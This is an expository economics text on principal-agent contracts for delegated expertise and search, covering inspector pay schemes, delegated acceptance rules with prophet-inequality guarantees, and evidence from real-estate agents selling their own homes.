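Sometimes a firm already has an option and pays an agent to say whether it is any good. For example, a buyer asks an inspector about a building, or an investor asks an analyst about a company. The agent gives an opinion instead of finding an option, and the firm then decides.

This means the agent may not investigate, or may investigate and misreport what they found. In *Contracts with endogenous information* (2008), Szalay credits Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987) with raising the question of how one contract can deal with both problems.

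### Making investigation better than guessing

Suppose a firm is considering a building that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound building would earn the firm 50 and a faulty one would lose it 60, so the firm wouldn't buy without information. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and reveals the building's condition. If the firm buys only when the building is sound, it gains 25 on average, or 24 after the cost of the inspection.

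Because the firm can't see whether the inspector looked, a flat fee gives the inspector no reason to look. A bonus paid only when the firm buys and the building proves sound doesn't work either, because an inspector who always says "sound" collects it as often as one who inspects. The firm therefore has to pay for advice against buying as well.

Let G be the pay for recommending a building that proves sound, and B the pay for advising against a purchase. Recommending a building that proves faulty earns nothing. The inspector can expect:

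- G/2 + B/2 − 1 from inspecting and reporting honestly
- G/2 from saying "sound" without looking
- B from saying "faulty" without looking

For the inspector, inspecting is at least as good as guessing "sound" if B is at least 2, and at least as good as guessing "faulty" if G is at least B + 2. The cheapest contract therefore pays 2 for advice against buying and 4 for a recommendation that proves right. The inspector receives 3 on average, which leaves a rent of 2, and the firm keeps 22.

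Gromb and Martimort's *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (2007) derives these payments in a more general model and shows that truthful reporting requires no extra payment. An inspector who planned to give the same report whatever they found would have no reason to pay for an inspection, so a contract that makes them inspect also makes them report truthfully.

The recruiter in earlier sections earned nothing without a suitable candidate, but the inspector can earn 2 by saying "faulty" without inspecting, so honest work has to pay at least that much. If the inspection were wrong 10% of the time, the rent would rise to 2.5. The rent also makes the firm use advice too rarely. If an inspection cost c, the firm would have to pay 3c on average, so it would hire an inspector only if c were below about 8.3. An inspection is worth having at any cost up to 25.

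Fines would remove the rent. The firm could pay the inspector 2 for recommending a sound building, charge 2 for recommending a faulty one, and pay nothing for advice against buying. The inspector would then earn zero on average from either kind of guessing, and also from inspecting. More generally, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) find in *Buying Opinions* that a principal can reach the first best with a risk-neutral agent if the penalties can be large enough, if the information is cheap enough, or if the principal doesn't ask the agent to learn too much.

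### When the firm never sees what it turned down

The contract pays for any advice against buying because the firm never learns whether that advice was right. Suppose the building's condition always became public, even if the firm didn't buy. The firm could then pay 2 for each correct report. A guess would be right half the time and earn 1 on average, the same as an inspection would earn after subtracting its cost. The rent would fall from 2 to 1.

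Gromb and Martimort show that the firm gets the same saving even if it rarely learns the truth about a rejected building. If it finds out 5% of the time, it can pay 40 for each warning that proves right and nothing for other warnings. An honest warning then still earns 2 on average, while a guess of "faulty" earns 1.

The firm could also create these checks itself by occasionally buying against the inspector's advice. If it did so 1% of the time, it would lose 0.30 on average from buying faulty buildings but save 1 in rent. It would have to offer 200 for a warning that proved right, so the method suits only a firm that can afford an occasional large payment.

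The firm must also keep its word. After a warning, it would rather pay the inspector 2 outright than risk buying a building it believes is faulty. An inspector who expects that offer can collect 2 by saying "faulty" without looking, and the firm is back to the original contract. *Principal and Expert Agent* (Malcomson, 2009) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a principal to gain from distorting decisions in this way when the agent is risk-averse.

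### One expert or two

A firm may want a second opinion. Suppose a faulty building would lose it 100 instead of 60, and each check costs 1 and is right 80% of the time. The firm should then make two checks and buy only if both are favourable. Gromb and Martimort's formulas give these results when the firm doesn't see what happens to rejected buildings:

| Arrangement | Total rent | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
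| One inspector, one check | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| One inspector, two checks | 20 | −8 |
| Two inspectors, each paid on their own report | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Two inspectors, paid partly for agreeing | 4.2 | 7.8 |

A second check by the same inspector is expensive for the firm because it may contradict the first. If the two results conflict, the odds return to even, where the one-check contract leaves the inspector indifferent between the two reports. The inspector therefore never gains from the second result and won't run the second check unless the firm raises the pay for both kinds of advice.

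Two inspectors can check each other. The best contract pays each of them 5.2 if both recommend the building and it proves sound, 4.2 if both advise against it, and nothing if they disagree. But both could say "faulty" without looking, and each would then earn 4.2, twice the rent from honest work.

The firm can cheat too, by bribing one inspector to change a negative report so that it doesn't have to pay the other. If the inspectors can coordinate their reports and the firm can offer such bribes, a contract that withstands both leaves a total rent of 33, and it is cheaper to have one inspector do both checks.

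### When pay can't depend on how the option turns out

A fault may take years to appear. Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, give the example of a roof that leaks only in very long, heavy rain. In their model, the firm can base pay on the inspector's findings and on its own decision, but not on the building's true condition. The findings are public, so the inspector can't lie about them. But the firm can't see how much care the inspector takes, which determines how precise the findings are.

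Suppose a careless inspection clears half of all buildings, whatever their condition. A careful one costs the inspector 1 and clears 90% of sound buildings and 10% of faulty ones. If half the buildings are sound, a careful inspector also clears half of all buildings. The results then give no evidence of care, so no payment based on them can make care worthwhile.

If only 30% of buildings are sound, careful inspections find fault 66% of the time and careless ones 50%. The firm can then get a careful inspection by paying 1/0.16 = 6.25 for each finding of fault, since that finding is the better sign of effort. If 70% are sound, the firm should instead pay for a clean result. The last column shows how much more the firm gains with a careful inspection than by deciding without one, after subtracting the cost of the inspection but not the rent. A faulty building again loses 60.

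| Share of buildings that are sound | Careful inspections that find fault | Result that earns the bonus | Bonus | Rent | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | Fault | 6.25 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| 45% | 54% | Fault | 25 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 50% | None works | None | None | 18.5 |
| 55% | 46% | Clean | 25 | 12.5 | 20.6 |
| 70% | 34% | Clean | 6.25 | 3.1 | 11.7 |

Between about 46% and 53%, the firm doesn't hire an inspector because the rent would exceed the value added. It loses a lot as a result, because information is most valuable when the firm is almost indifferent between buying and not buying, here at about 55%.

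In Chade and Kovrijnykh's general model, effort e raises the chance that a good option gets a favourable result by βₕη(e) and lowers that chance for a bad option by βₗη(e). If a share γ of options is good, effort changes the overall chance of a favourable result by

η(e) × [γβₕ − (1 − γ)βₗ]

This is zero when γ = βₗ/(βₗ + βₕ), and the firm rewards bad news when γ is below that share. If care only helps to detect faults, βₕ is zero and the critical share is 100%, so the firm always rewards bad news. Building inspection is probably close to this case. A headhunter's effort may also improve the candidates. Rewarding good news then encourages both careful assessment and improvement only if the pool is good enough.

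### Inspecting one option after another

A firm that could observe the inspector's effort would ask for the same care in every inspection and buy the first building that passed. If 30% of buildings are sound and there are always more to inspect, this takes 2.9 inspections on average and produces a surplus of 24.4.

When effort is hidden, the inspector's reward for finding a fault can be further work. Suppose the firm pays nothing for the first inspection and 3.125 for each further one until it buys. Finding a fault keeps the inspector employed, which is worth 6.25 in future profit. Care raises the chance of finding a fault by 16 percentage points, so the benefit of care to the inspector is 1, exactly what it costs. The total rent is 3.125, the same as for a single building, and the firm keeps 21.3.

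Chade and Kovrijnykh likewise find that when good options are scarce, the agent's promised future pay rises with each rejection. Once the promise is large enough, the agent takes first-best care, and the principal can pay a flat fee per inspection, which is what home inspectors usually charge. But where most buildings are sound, a flat fee would encourage carelessness, because careless inspectors find more faults and so stay employed longer.

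In that case the firm rewards favourable results, and each rejection lowers the inspector's promised pay. The inspector's care varies with their luck, even though the buildings are no different. If the promised pay falls to zero, the inspector stops trying, and the firm either buys a building without information or ends the search.

The firm may also do better by deciding at random whether to buy a building that has passed. Buying ends the relationship, so the firm must pay any reward at once. If it keeps searching, it can promise the reward for later and use the same money to motivate further inspections. Suppose it owes the inspector 4 for a favourable result. It could toss a coin and either buy and pay nothing or keep searching with a promise worth 8, which leaves the inspector's expected reward at 4. If continuing would have required a rent of 6 anyway, the promise adds only 2 to the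 firm's costs in the half of cases where the search continues.

The firm passes up half of the cleared buildings to get this saving, but Chade and Kovrijnykh prove that the saving is sometimes larger than the loss. The firm has to commit to the toss in advance, because buying a building it has just refused could be more profitable than searching on. A home buyer would find this commitment hard to make. The advantage also disappears if the firm can buy several buildings, since buying one then doesn't end the relationship.

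### When the evidence about the truth is noisy

Firms often get some evidence before they learn the truth. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a consultant who predicts whether a product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay the consultant before it knows whether the prediction is right, but it can base the payment on early sales or customer surveys.

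Suppose a product is equally likely to be profitable or unprofitable, and a consultant can find out which at a cost of 1. The firm sees early sales whatever the consultant reports, and these are strong for 70% of profitable products and 30% of unprofitable ones. The firm can pay the consultant 5 whenever the report and the sales agree. An informed consultant is then paid 70% of the time and one who guesses 50% of the time, so both earn 2.5 after costs. This rent would be only 1 if the firm could base pay on whether the product is actually profitable.

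The same contract still works with less reliable evidence, but it costs more. If sales agreed with the truth only 51% of the time, the firm would have to pay 100 for a match and leave the agent a rent of 50. Xia proves that a principal can induce any feasible learning however noisy the evidence is, as long as enough repetitions of it would reveal how likely each state is.

The firm may be able to choose which evidence to base pay on. Suppose a survey is favourable for 50% of profitable products and 20% of unprofitable ones. A favourable survey is 2.5 times as likely for a profitable product as for an unprofitable one, while strong sales are 2.33 times as likely, so a favourable survey is slightly stronger evidence of profitability. But basing pay on the survey leaves the consultant a rent of 3.0, compared with 2.5 for sales. Xia shows that with two states and two possible results, the better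 basis for pay is the evidence whose two likelihood ratios are further apart. These are 2.33 and 0.43 for sales and 2.5 and 0.63 for the survey, so sales are the cheaper basis whatever the firm wants the consultant to learn.

Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, model investigations that can fail. They prove that if the principal eventually sees the truth, paying only for reports that match it is optimal, so honesty and profit do not conflict. When feedback is noisy, they show that an optimal contract can still encourage honesty if true reports are clearly more valuable to the principal than false ones. A numerical report, such as a sales forecast, will rarely match the truth exactly. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) considers a simple alternative that pays the agent the whole budget if the report is close enough and nothing otherwise.

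### Paying for proof

If the expert can find proof that nobody can fake, the firm doesn't have to pay for unsupported opinions. The firm still has to decide which proof to reward, as in Zou's model of an expert with a private estimate of whether a claim is true.

Suppose the expert is 80% sure that the claim is true and searches hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding proof if it exists. If they look for proof that the claim is true and find none, there is still a two-thirds chance that it is true. The buyer accepts the claim either way, so the search was useless. If they look for proof that the claim is false, they have a 10% chance of finding it and preventing a mistake. A buyer who knew the expert's estimate would therefore pay for proof of whichever answer looked less likely. But when the estimate is private, an expert who could choose which proof to be paid for would misreport it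 to get the reward for the proof they expect to find.

Zou finds that the buyer should offer equal rewards for both kinds of proof when searching takes little effort. Experts then look for proof of what they already believe, but they search so thoroughly that failing to find it is informative. In the example, if the chance of finding proof that exists is above 75%, a failed search makes the claim more likely false than true.

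Once searching costs enough, the buyer should reward only one kind of proof, even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the buyer pays only for proof that the claim is true, experts who doubt the claim have to look for evidence against their own view, and any they find changes the decision. If a wrong decision costs the buyer 1, the reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185 when the buyer switches to rewarding one kind of proof. The chance of paying it falls from 73% to 45%, so the average payment falls from 0.118 to 0.083, but the buyer makes more mistakes.

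At a still higher search cost, the best reward drops abruptly. Experts then search less hard, and some of the proof the buyer pays for has no effect on its decision. In one of Zou's examples, proof has no effect if it comes from an expert who is more than about 53% sure that the claim is true. The buyer can't avoid paying these experts, because the same reward motivates the doubters whose proof does change its decision.

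## Limiting what the agent may propose, without payment

Sometimes a principal can't base pay on the result. A regulator can't pay companies to propose mergers that help consumers, for example, and an employee on a fixed salary earns the same whatever they find. The principal can still announce in advance which results it will accept. The agent searches because they benefit if their proposal is accepted. Companies profit from merging, and a manager with a vacancy gets a new colleague.

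### Why refuse a good project

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can verify the characteristics of the project the agent chooses but doesn't know which other projects were available. An earlier version (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) began with a question about merger policy.

Suppose a regulator wants the largest total gain for companies and consumers. Merging with a rival would raise a company's profit by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Merging with a supplier would raise the company's profit by 5 and benefit consumers by 5, for a total gain of 10. If the regulator allows every merger with a positive total gain, the company proposes merging with the rival. If the regulator refuses any merger that harms consumers, the company proposes merging with the supplier instead.

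But if no suitable supplier is available, refusing the rival merger loses the regulator a gain of 6. If a supplier is available with probability q, refusal brings 10q on average, so it is worthwhile when q is above 60%. More generally, the principal should refuse a project worth less to it than the expected value of what the agent would propose instead.

The bar should therefore be higher for projects the agent likes more, because the agent then has more alternatives to fall back on. Suppose a project's value to the principal is uniform between −1 and 1, and its value u to the agent is uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the principal's value. If the agent has μ projects on average, following a Poisson distribution, and the principal cares only about its own value, the lowest value it should accept is

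r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

With four projects on average, the principal accepts any project with a positive value to itself if the agent gains nothing from it, but requires a value of 0.5 if the agent gains the maximum. With 40 projects on average, the value required when the agent gains the maximum rises to 0.91.

The principal has to keep to its rule. A regulator who hears that no supplier is available would like to approve the rival merger after all, and a company that expects this will always say there is no supplier. *The Art of Waiting* (Mallick and Teoman, 2023) studies a principal who can't commit, and describes an agent who withholds proposals the principal favours to get another approved.

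Random approval could do better than either rule. Suppose the regulator approves a rival merger just under half the time, and a company it turns down can't propose anything else. The company expects slightly less than 5 from proposing the rival merger, so it proposes a supplier merger when it can. If a supplier is available half the time, the regulator gains about 6.5 on average, compared with 6 from allowing both mergers and 5 from banning the rival one. Armstrong and Vickers set such schemes aside partly because it is hard to imagine a principal committing to them.

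### When the agent has to search

A strict rule can also discourage the agent from searching. Suppose a manager pays 0.02 to examine each candidate and gains 0.08 from filling the post, whoever takes it. Candidates' values to the firm are again uniform between 0 and 1. If the firm accepts only candidates worth at least T, each examination brings the manager 0.08 × (1 − T) on average.

| Lowest value accepted | Manager's expected gain from a draw | Average draws | Manager's gain after costs | Average value to the firm |
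|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.024 | 3.3 | 0.013 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.020 | 4 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.76 | 0.019 | None | 0 | 0 |

Raising the bar as far as 0.75 improves the proposals. Just above that, a draw costs the manager more than it brings, and the search stops. If the manager gained only 0.07 from filling the post, the search would stop at a bar of about 0.71. A firm that isn't sure of the manager's gain should therefore choose a bar of 0.70. If its first estimate was right, it loses only 0.025 by doing so.

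A manager who gains a lot from filling the post may search too much. With a gain of 0.50, the manager would accept a bar as high as 0.96 and make 25 draws on average. Raising the bar from the efficient level of 0.80 to 0.96 would gain the firm 0.08 but cost the manager an extra 0.40. A firm that doesn't bear the cost of the search has no reason to set the bar lower.

When the agent gains more from some projects than others, the need to motivate search can reverse the slope of the rule. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule is then a straight line, whatever the distribution of projects. Without discounting, it slopes downwards, so the principal is more lenient towards projects the agent likes. Accepting these projects gives the agent more reason to search than accepting projects that are worth as much to the principal but little to the agent.

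In the paper's example, values are distributed as before, but the agent pays for each new project. If a project costs 0.10 to find, the bar is 0.81 for a project worth nothing to the agent and falls to 0.49 for one worth 1. The principal receives 0.81 on average, compared with 0.80 under the best uniform bar, which is 0.60. If a project costs 0.30 to find, the bar falls from 0.44 to −0.52 over the same range. The principal then accepts some projects that harm it, because the agent wouldn't search otherwise.

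### How much a principal can lose by delegating

Finding the best rule requires knowing what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask what a principal can guarantee itself without this knowledge. In their main model, the agent examines n candidates without paying for each one and proposes one of them. They compare delegation with a principal who sees all n and takes the best:

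ratio = principal's average payoff from delegating / average value of the best candidate

Suppose there are five candidates with values uniform between 0 and 1, so the best is worth 0.83 on average. If the firm accepts anyone, an agent who prefers the candidates the firm likes least will propose someone worth 0.17 on average. If the firm accepts only candidates worth at least 0.65, even this agent brings the firm 0.69 on average, or 83% of the best candidate's average value.

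Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that there is always a cutoff that gives a ratio of at least one half. Their proof uses a prophet inequality, which compares a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees random values one at a time and can keep only one, deciding whether to take each value before seeing the next. The prophet sees them all and takes the largest. The inequality guarantees that the gambler can get, on average, at least a certain fraction of the prophet's average.

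If the candidates are lined up in order of the agent's preference, the agent proposes the first one the firm will accept, just as a gambler with a fixed cutoff takes the first value that passes. A cutoff that protects the gambler whatever order the values come in therefore also protects the firm whatever the agent's preferences are, as long as the agent prefers an accepted proposal to none.

For the proof, let M be the value of the best candidate and set the cutoff T at its median, so that M passes T half the time. The best value can't exceed T by more than the total amount by which all the candidates exceed it, so

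E[M] ≤ T + Σ E[max(xᵢ − T, 0)]

Under delegation, at least one candidate passes half the time, and the firm then gets at least T. It also gets the excess above T of whichever candidate the agent proposes. Count this excess only when a single candidate passes, because the agent then has no choice. For any candidate i, the others all fail at least half the time, and whether they fail doesn't depend on xᵢ. The firm's average payoff is therefore at least

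½T + ½ Σ E[max(xᵢ − T, 0)] ≥ ½E[M]

If a candidate has a positive probability of being worth exactly T, the firm may have to refuse that value instead of accepting it, but one of these two rules always works.

No rule of this kind can guarantee the firm more than half of what it would get on average if it saw every option itself. Suppose one option is always worth 1, and another has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. A firm that sees both gets 1.99 on average. If the agent prefers the safe option and the firm accepts it, the agent always proposes it and the firm gets 1. If the firm refuses the safe option, it gets only the risky one, worth 1 on average.

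The guarantee rises to about 63% if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the firm's and values vary continuously. It approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows if the firm can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal. The firm then sets a higher bar for candidates the agent likes more, as in Armstrong and Vickers' model without search.

The median is a threshold designed for the worst case. With five candidates it is 0.87, and the agent with opposite preferences would bring the firm only 0.46. A firm that knows the distribution is uniform does much better with a threshold of 0.65.

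The firm also has to know n. If it sets the median cutoff for 20 candidates, 0.97, but the agent examines only five, at least one passes only 16% of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how much the agent has searched may matter more than knowing what the agent gains.

### A guarantee when each examination has a cost

In their second model, Kleinberg and Kleinberg let the agent choose how much to search, but they simplify what the agent can find. Option i works with probability pᵢ and costs cᵢ to check. If it works, it is worth xᵢ to the principal and yᵢ to the agent, and otherwise it is worth nothing to either. Both sides know all these numbers, and the options work or fail independently. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also subtract the cost of every check from the principal's payoff, because they treat the agent's search costs as a waste that the principal cares about.

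The guarantee also requires that cᵢ be at most pᵢyᵢ, so that the agent would be willing to check any option if it were the only one the principal accepted. If product B costs 5 to examine and succeeds a quarter of the time, an agent who gains only 15 from a success won't examine it under any acceptance rule.

The principal accepts an option only if its index, xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ, reaches a cutoff. The agent ranks the permitted options by its own index, yᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ, checks them in that order and proposes the first that works. With a suitable cutoff, the principal's average payoff after costs is at least half of what it could earn by searching in the best order itself.

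The proof replaces each option's value with its capped value, which is the index if the option works and zero if it doesn't. The agent proposes a working option as soon as they find it, so the average payoff after costs equals the average capped value of the proposal. The agent therefore acts like a gambler who takes the first capped value above a cutoff. Weitzman's rule earns the average of the largest capped value, and the gambler gets at least half of that.

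In the earlier example, product A costs 1 to examine and is always worth 10 to the firm, while product B is worth 40 when it succeeds. Their indices are 9 and 20, and a firm that searched for itself would earn 11.75. Suppose the agent gains 30 from A and 25 from a successful B. If the firm accepts both, the agent examines A and stops, so the firm earns 9. If it accepts only B, it earns 5. Under the better rule, the firm earns 77% of 11.75, whereas payments specified for each product would let it earn the full amount.

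If the agent can check only a limited number of options, Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee falls to about 32% of the value of the best search under the same limit. They left open the case in which the agent pays for repeated draws from one distribution, as the manager does in the table above.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee for costly search fails if an option can turn out well for the agent but badly for the principal. *Delegated Pandora's box* proves that with more than two possible outcomes, no fixed fraction can be guaranteed, even if the agent may deliver only one option.

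Suppose there are 100 options, and examining one costs the firm 1 and the agent 1. Each option has a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 to the firm and nothing to the agent. Otherwise it is worth nothing to the firm and 1.02 to the agent. The agent searches only for the 1.02, so it won't search unless the firm accepts that outcome from at least one option. The agent then examines that option and almost always stops. The firm earns about 9 on average, compared with about 571 if it searches for itself.

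If the firm pays the whole cost of searching, the agent may instead search too much. A manager who prefers some acceptable candidates to others might interview all 50 people in a pool to find a favourite, which would cost the firm 1.00. *Delegated Pandora's box* shows that this arrangement doesn't guarantee a fixed fraction either.

A fixed fraction becomes possible again if the firm can split the cost differently for each option. It might pay most of the cost of interviewing promising candidates and leave the agent to pay for the others. But like any reimbursement, this fails when the firm can't see the search, because the agent can claim for interviews with promising candidates they never met.

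Timing can also destroy the guarantee. An investment adviser may have to recommend an opportunity before it expires, without knowing what will come next. Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Delegated Online Search*, study an agent who must propose or discard each option as it arrives and can make only one proposal. Their example has two rounds:

| Round | Chance | Value to the agent | Value to the principal |
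|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 4 |

A principal choosing for itself would take the 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for a 4, earning 5 on average. If the principal lets the agent propose the option worth 16 to the agent, the agent always waits for that option, since a one-in-four chance of 16 is better than the 3 it could get without waiting. The principal then gets at most 4. It does best to refuse that option, even though the option is worth 4 to it, and to accept only the 8 in the first round and the agent's less valuable option in the second, which earns it 4.25 on average.

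With n rounds, the principal may be unable to guarantee itself more than a fraction of order 1/n. It can always get a 1/n fraction by accepting proposals only from the round with the highest average value. Braun and colleagues find better guarantees when the agent's largest possible gain isn't too many times its smallest.

When the principal wants several items, an agent who sees everything before proposing can do much better than a gambler who sees the items one at a time. If the limits on which items fit together are complicated, the gambler can't be sure of any fixed fraction of the prophet's payoff. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* that a principal who delegates can guarantee more than 41% of that payoff under any limit, such as a budget, where removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set.

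The earlier guarantee was about 11%. Abdi and colleagues also show that no rule can guarantee more than about 48% in general, so these problems are harder than those with matroid limits, where half is possible. Their rules rely on the agent gaining something from every item. The agent then never leaves out an item that the principal would accept along with the rest, so some valuable items end up in every proposal the agent might make. A much simpler rule, which accepts any set whose total value passes a cutoff, guarantees 30%.

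### When the principal must pay to check a proposal

All these rules assume that the principal can see what a proposal is worth. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the agent can lie about a proposal's value, and the principal must pay to inspect it. The principal can also inspect other options or take one without inspecting it.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, each with a 1% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing, and an inspection costs the firm 0.05. The firm wouldn't search on its own, because an inspection brings in only 0.01 on average. But an agent who knows the candidates can name one, and the firm can hire that person if an inspection confirms the claim. At least one candidate is good 63% of the time, so the firm earns about 0.58 on average even if it has to inspect someone every time.

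When inspections are expensive, asking for a proposal is worse than hiring any candidate without an inspection. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and an inspection costs 0.60. The firm gets at most 0.40 if it checks a proposal, compared with an expected 0.50 if it hires anyone uninspected.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that neither inspecting a single proposal nor searching without the agent guarantees a fixed fraction of what the best rule would earn. When consulting the agent is free, a principal can guarantee a third of that amount by either inspecting the one option the agent proposes or taking the option with the highest average value uninspected, whichever plan is better. The guarantee is half if every option costs the same to inspect. The benchmark is the best rule for a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences, so these fractions aren't directly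 comparable with Kleinberg and Kleinberg's.

### Requiring a minimum number of candidates

The principal may also need the agent's knowledge to set the bar. Bajoori and Wirtz's minimum-offer rule, which makes a false report slower than a true one, also works for the recruiting firm that doesn't know whether its field is good or bad.

In that example, the right bar is 0.80 in a good field and 0.62 in a bad one. A salaried employee who wants to finish quickly would call a good field bad, because that cuts the average search from five draws to 2.6. If the firm requires at least k candidates after such a report, the lie takes

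k + 0.62ᵏ/0.38

draws on average. The second term covers the further search needed if none of the first k candidates passes. Requiring four candidates isn't enough, because the lie then takes 4.4 draws. Requiring five raises it to 5.2, so honesty becomes quicker.

When the field really is bad, the requirement lengthens the average search from 4.4 draws to 6.2 but raises the average value of the best candidate only from 0.71 to 0.72. Bajoori and Wirtz find that a single rule for both markets can be better if a difficult market is likely enough. Such a rule lowers the bar as the search goes on, since each failure makes the principal more confident that the market is difficult.

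The firm must be able to verify the number of candidates, or at least make it hard for the employee to invent them. It must also verify that the chosen candidate passes the bar, but it doesn't need to know what the rejected candidates were worth. Bajoori and Wirtz leave rejected offers out of the rule because the employee could alter or hide them.

Like the menu of bonuses, the requirement fails if the employee can search before reporting on the field. In a good field, they could secretly examine up to five candidates. If one passes 0.80, they stop and report a good field. If none does, they report a bad field and present the best of the five if that candidate passes 0.62, or otherwise continue until someone does. This takes 3.6 draws on average, compared with five for an employee who reports honestly at the start.

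## Checking whether agents really stop too early

In theory, an agent who gets only part of the value stops searching too soon. This is hard to check because the data usually show only how long a deal took and what it was worth, and rarely include the options the agent passed over or never looked for. To judge whether a deal came too early, researchers need a comparison, most naturally with an agent searching on their own behalf.

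House sales offer a way to test this. Each offer from a buyer is a draw, and the agent influences when the search stops by advising the owner to accept or wait. Agents who sell their own homes keep the whole price, so they should hold out for as long as is worthwhile. In the running example, a searcher who keeps everything makes, on average, five draws and finds a result worth 0.90, while one on a 25% commission makes 2.5 draws and finds a result worth 0.80. If agents stop early for clients, clients' homes should sell sooner and for less than agents' own homes.

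Several other explanations predict a lower price for clients too:

| Explanation | Client's price | Client's time to sell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops too early | Lower | Shorter |
| The client is in a hurry | Lower | Shorter |
| Agents own better homes than the data record | Lower | About the same |
| The agent neglects the client's sale | Lower | Longer |

A client in a hurry is the hardest explanation to rule out. If delay costs the client 0.08 per draw, a perfectly loyal agent accepts the first offer of at least 0.6, makes 2.5 draws on average and gets an average price of 0.80, the same as the agent on a 25% commission. Better homes are easier to rule out as an explanation if the data include the time to sell. When every offer is 0.10 higher, the efficient threshold also rises by 0.10, so the price rises but the search takes no longer.

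### When agents sell their own homes

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared almost 100,000 home sales around Chicago, about 3% of which involved an agent's own home. They controlled for the recorded features of each home, its town and date of sale, and 61 words and phrases from the listings. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage, for instance on streets with mixed housing, where owners can learn little about their own home from a neighbour's sale price.

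A small commission gives the agent almost no reason to wait for that 3.7%. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 and the agent keeps 1.5% after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and their own firm. A price 3.7% higher adds $11,100, of which the agent gets about $167, or less than $18 for each extra day. The owner gets over $10,000 after paying the full 6% commission.

By these figures, the owner gains about $1,100 per extra day, far more than it normally costs to keep a $300,000 house for a day. Clients may be making a mistake this expensive on their agents' advice, but the size of the gain gives some reason to suspect that part of the gap has nothing to do with waiting.

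Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005), in *Conflicts between principals and agents*, had already found that agents sold their own houses for about 4.5% more than clients' houses. They report that agents' own houses sold no faster, which supports early stopping less strongly than the delay that Levitt and Syverson found. If agents get a higher price without searching longer, they may simply own better houses or bargain harder for themselves.

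### Better houses or longer searches

Both papers acknowledge that agents may own better houses. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, tested this using agents' listing descriptions, which may mention details that the standard data fields leave out, such as a granite worktop or a need for repairs. The study used sales in Atlanta from 2007 to 2016 and in Phoenix from 2000 to 2013, excluding foreclosures and other distressed sales.

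The method starts with the 2,000 most common words. It selects the words that best predict the price and those that best predict whether the seller is an agent, then controls for both sets. The second set matters because a word can have only a small effect on price but appear much more often in agents' own listings. Many of these words describe something new in the house, which suggests that agents make modest improvements before they sell.

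The estimated price gap shrank as the controls improved. These figures compare homes in the same census tract:

| City | No words | Levitt and Syverson's words | Words selected by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3.3% | 2.1% | No significant gap |
| Phoenix | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Adding more than 1,000 controls might have shrunk the gap by chance. To check, Liu, Nowak and Smith shuffled the descriptions randomly among the houses and ran the analysis again. The gap returned almost to its original size, so the content of the descriptions had reduced it. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), also concludes that the earlier estimates left out important information about the houses.

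This is strong evidence that 3.7% overstates how much clients lose through early stopping. Clients may still lose something, since a gap remained in Phoenix and a statistically insignificant gap isn't necessarily zero. The controls may also mask a different agency problem, poor advice. If agents know which cheap improvements raise the price but don't bother to tell clients, the analysis counts the resulting price gap as a difference between houses.

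In *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, Xie (2018) used data from Indiana and found that the clients' homes that sold faster and for less than agents' own homes belonged mainly to institutions. Xie also finds that institutions are keen to sell and willing to take a lower price for a quick sale, so an agent who accepts an early offer for such a client may be doing what the client wants.

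The differences in Xie's data also came mainly from agents with little or moderate experience. If the commission were the whole explanation, experienced agents on similar rates should stop early too. Experienced agents may bargain better, or they may care more about their reputation, which gives them a reason beyond the commission to hold out.

### Other evidence from house sales

Some owners pay an agent a flat fee to do little more than list the house on the multiple listing service, the database that agents share. HousingWire's *Can my agent get better deal than others* reports on a study of sales in Charlotte, Minneapolis and Houston from 2000 to 2019, in which these houses sold for 1% to 4% more than those listed by agents on commission.

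This can be consistent with the theory, even though a flat fee gives an agent no reason to search, because the agent helps so little that the owner largely runs the search and keeps the gain from waiting. The comparison is therefore closer to one between delegating and searching in person. Owners who choose a flat fee may also be more patient or have houses that are easier to sell, so the fee may not explain the whole difference.

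A rule change in Dallas is weak evidence that the length of the search affects the sale price. Agents there could once market a home privately for weeks before listing it, and such homes sold for 3.3% more. A new rule then required agents to list a home within one business day of marketing it publicly. According to Real Estate News' *Pocket listings really do sell for more at least in Dallas* (2026), the results changed starkly after that. The researcher, Hayunga, was hesitant to speculate but thinks the shorter search is the likely reason. Other market conditions may also have changed.

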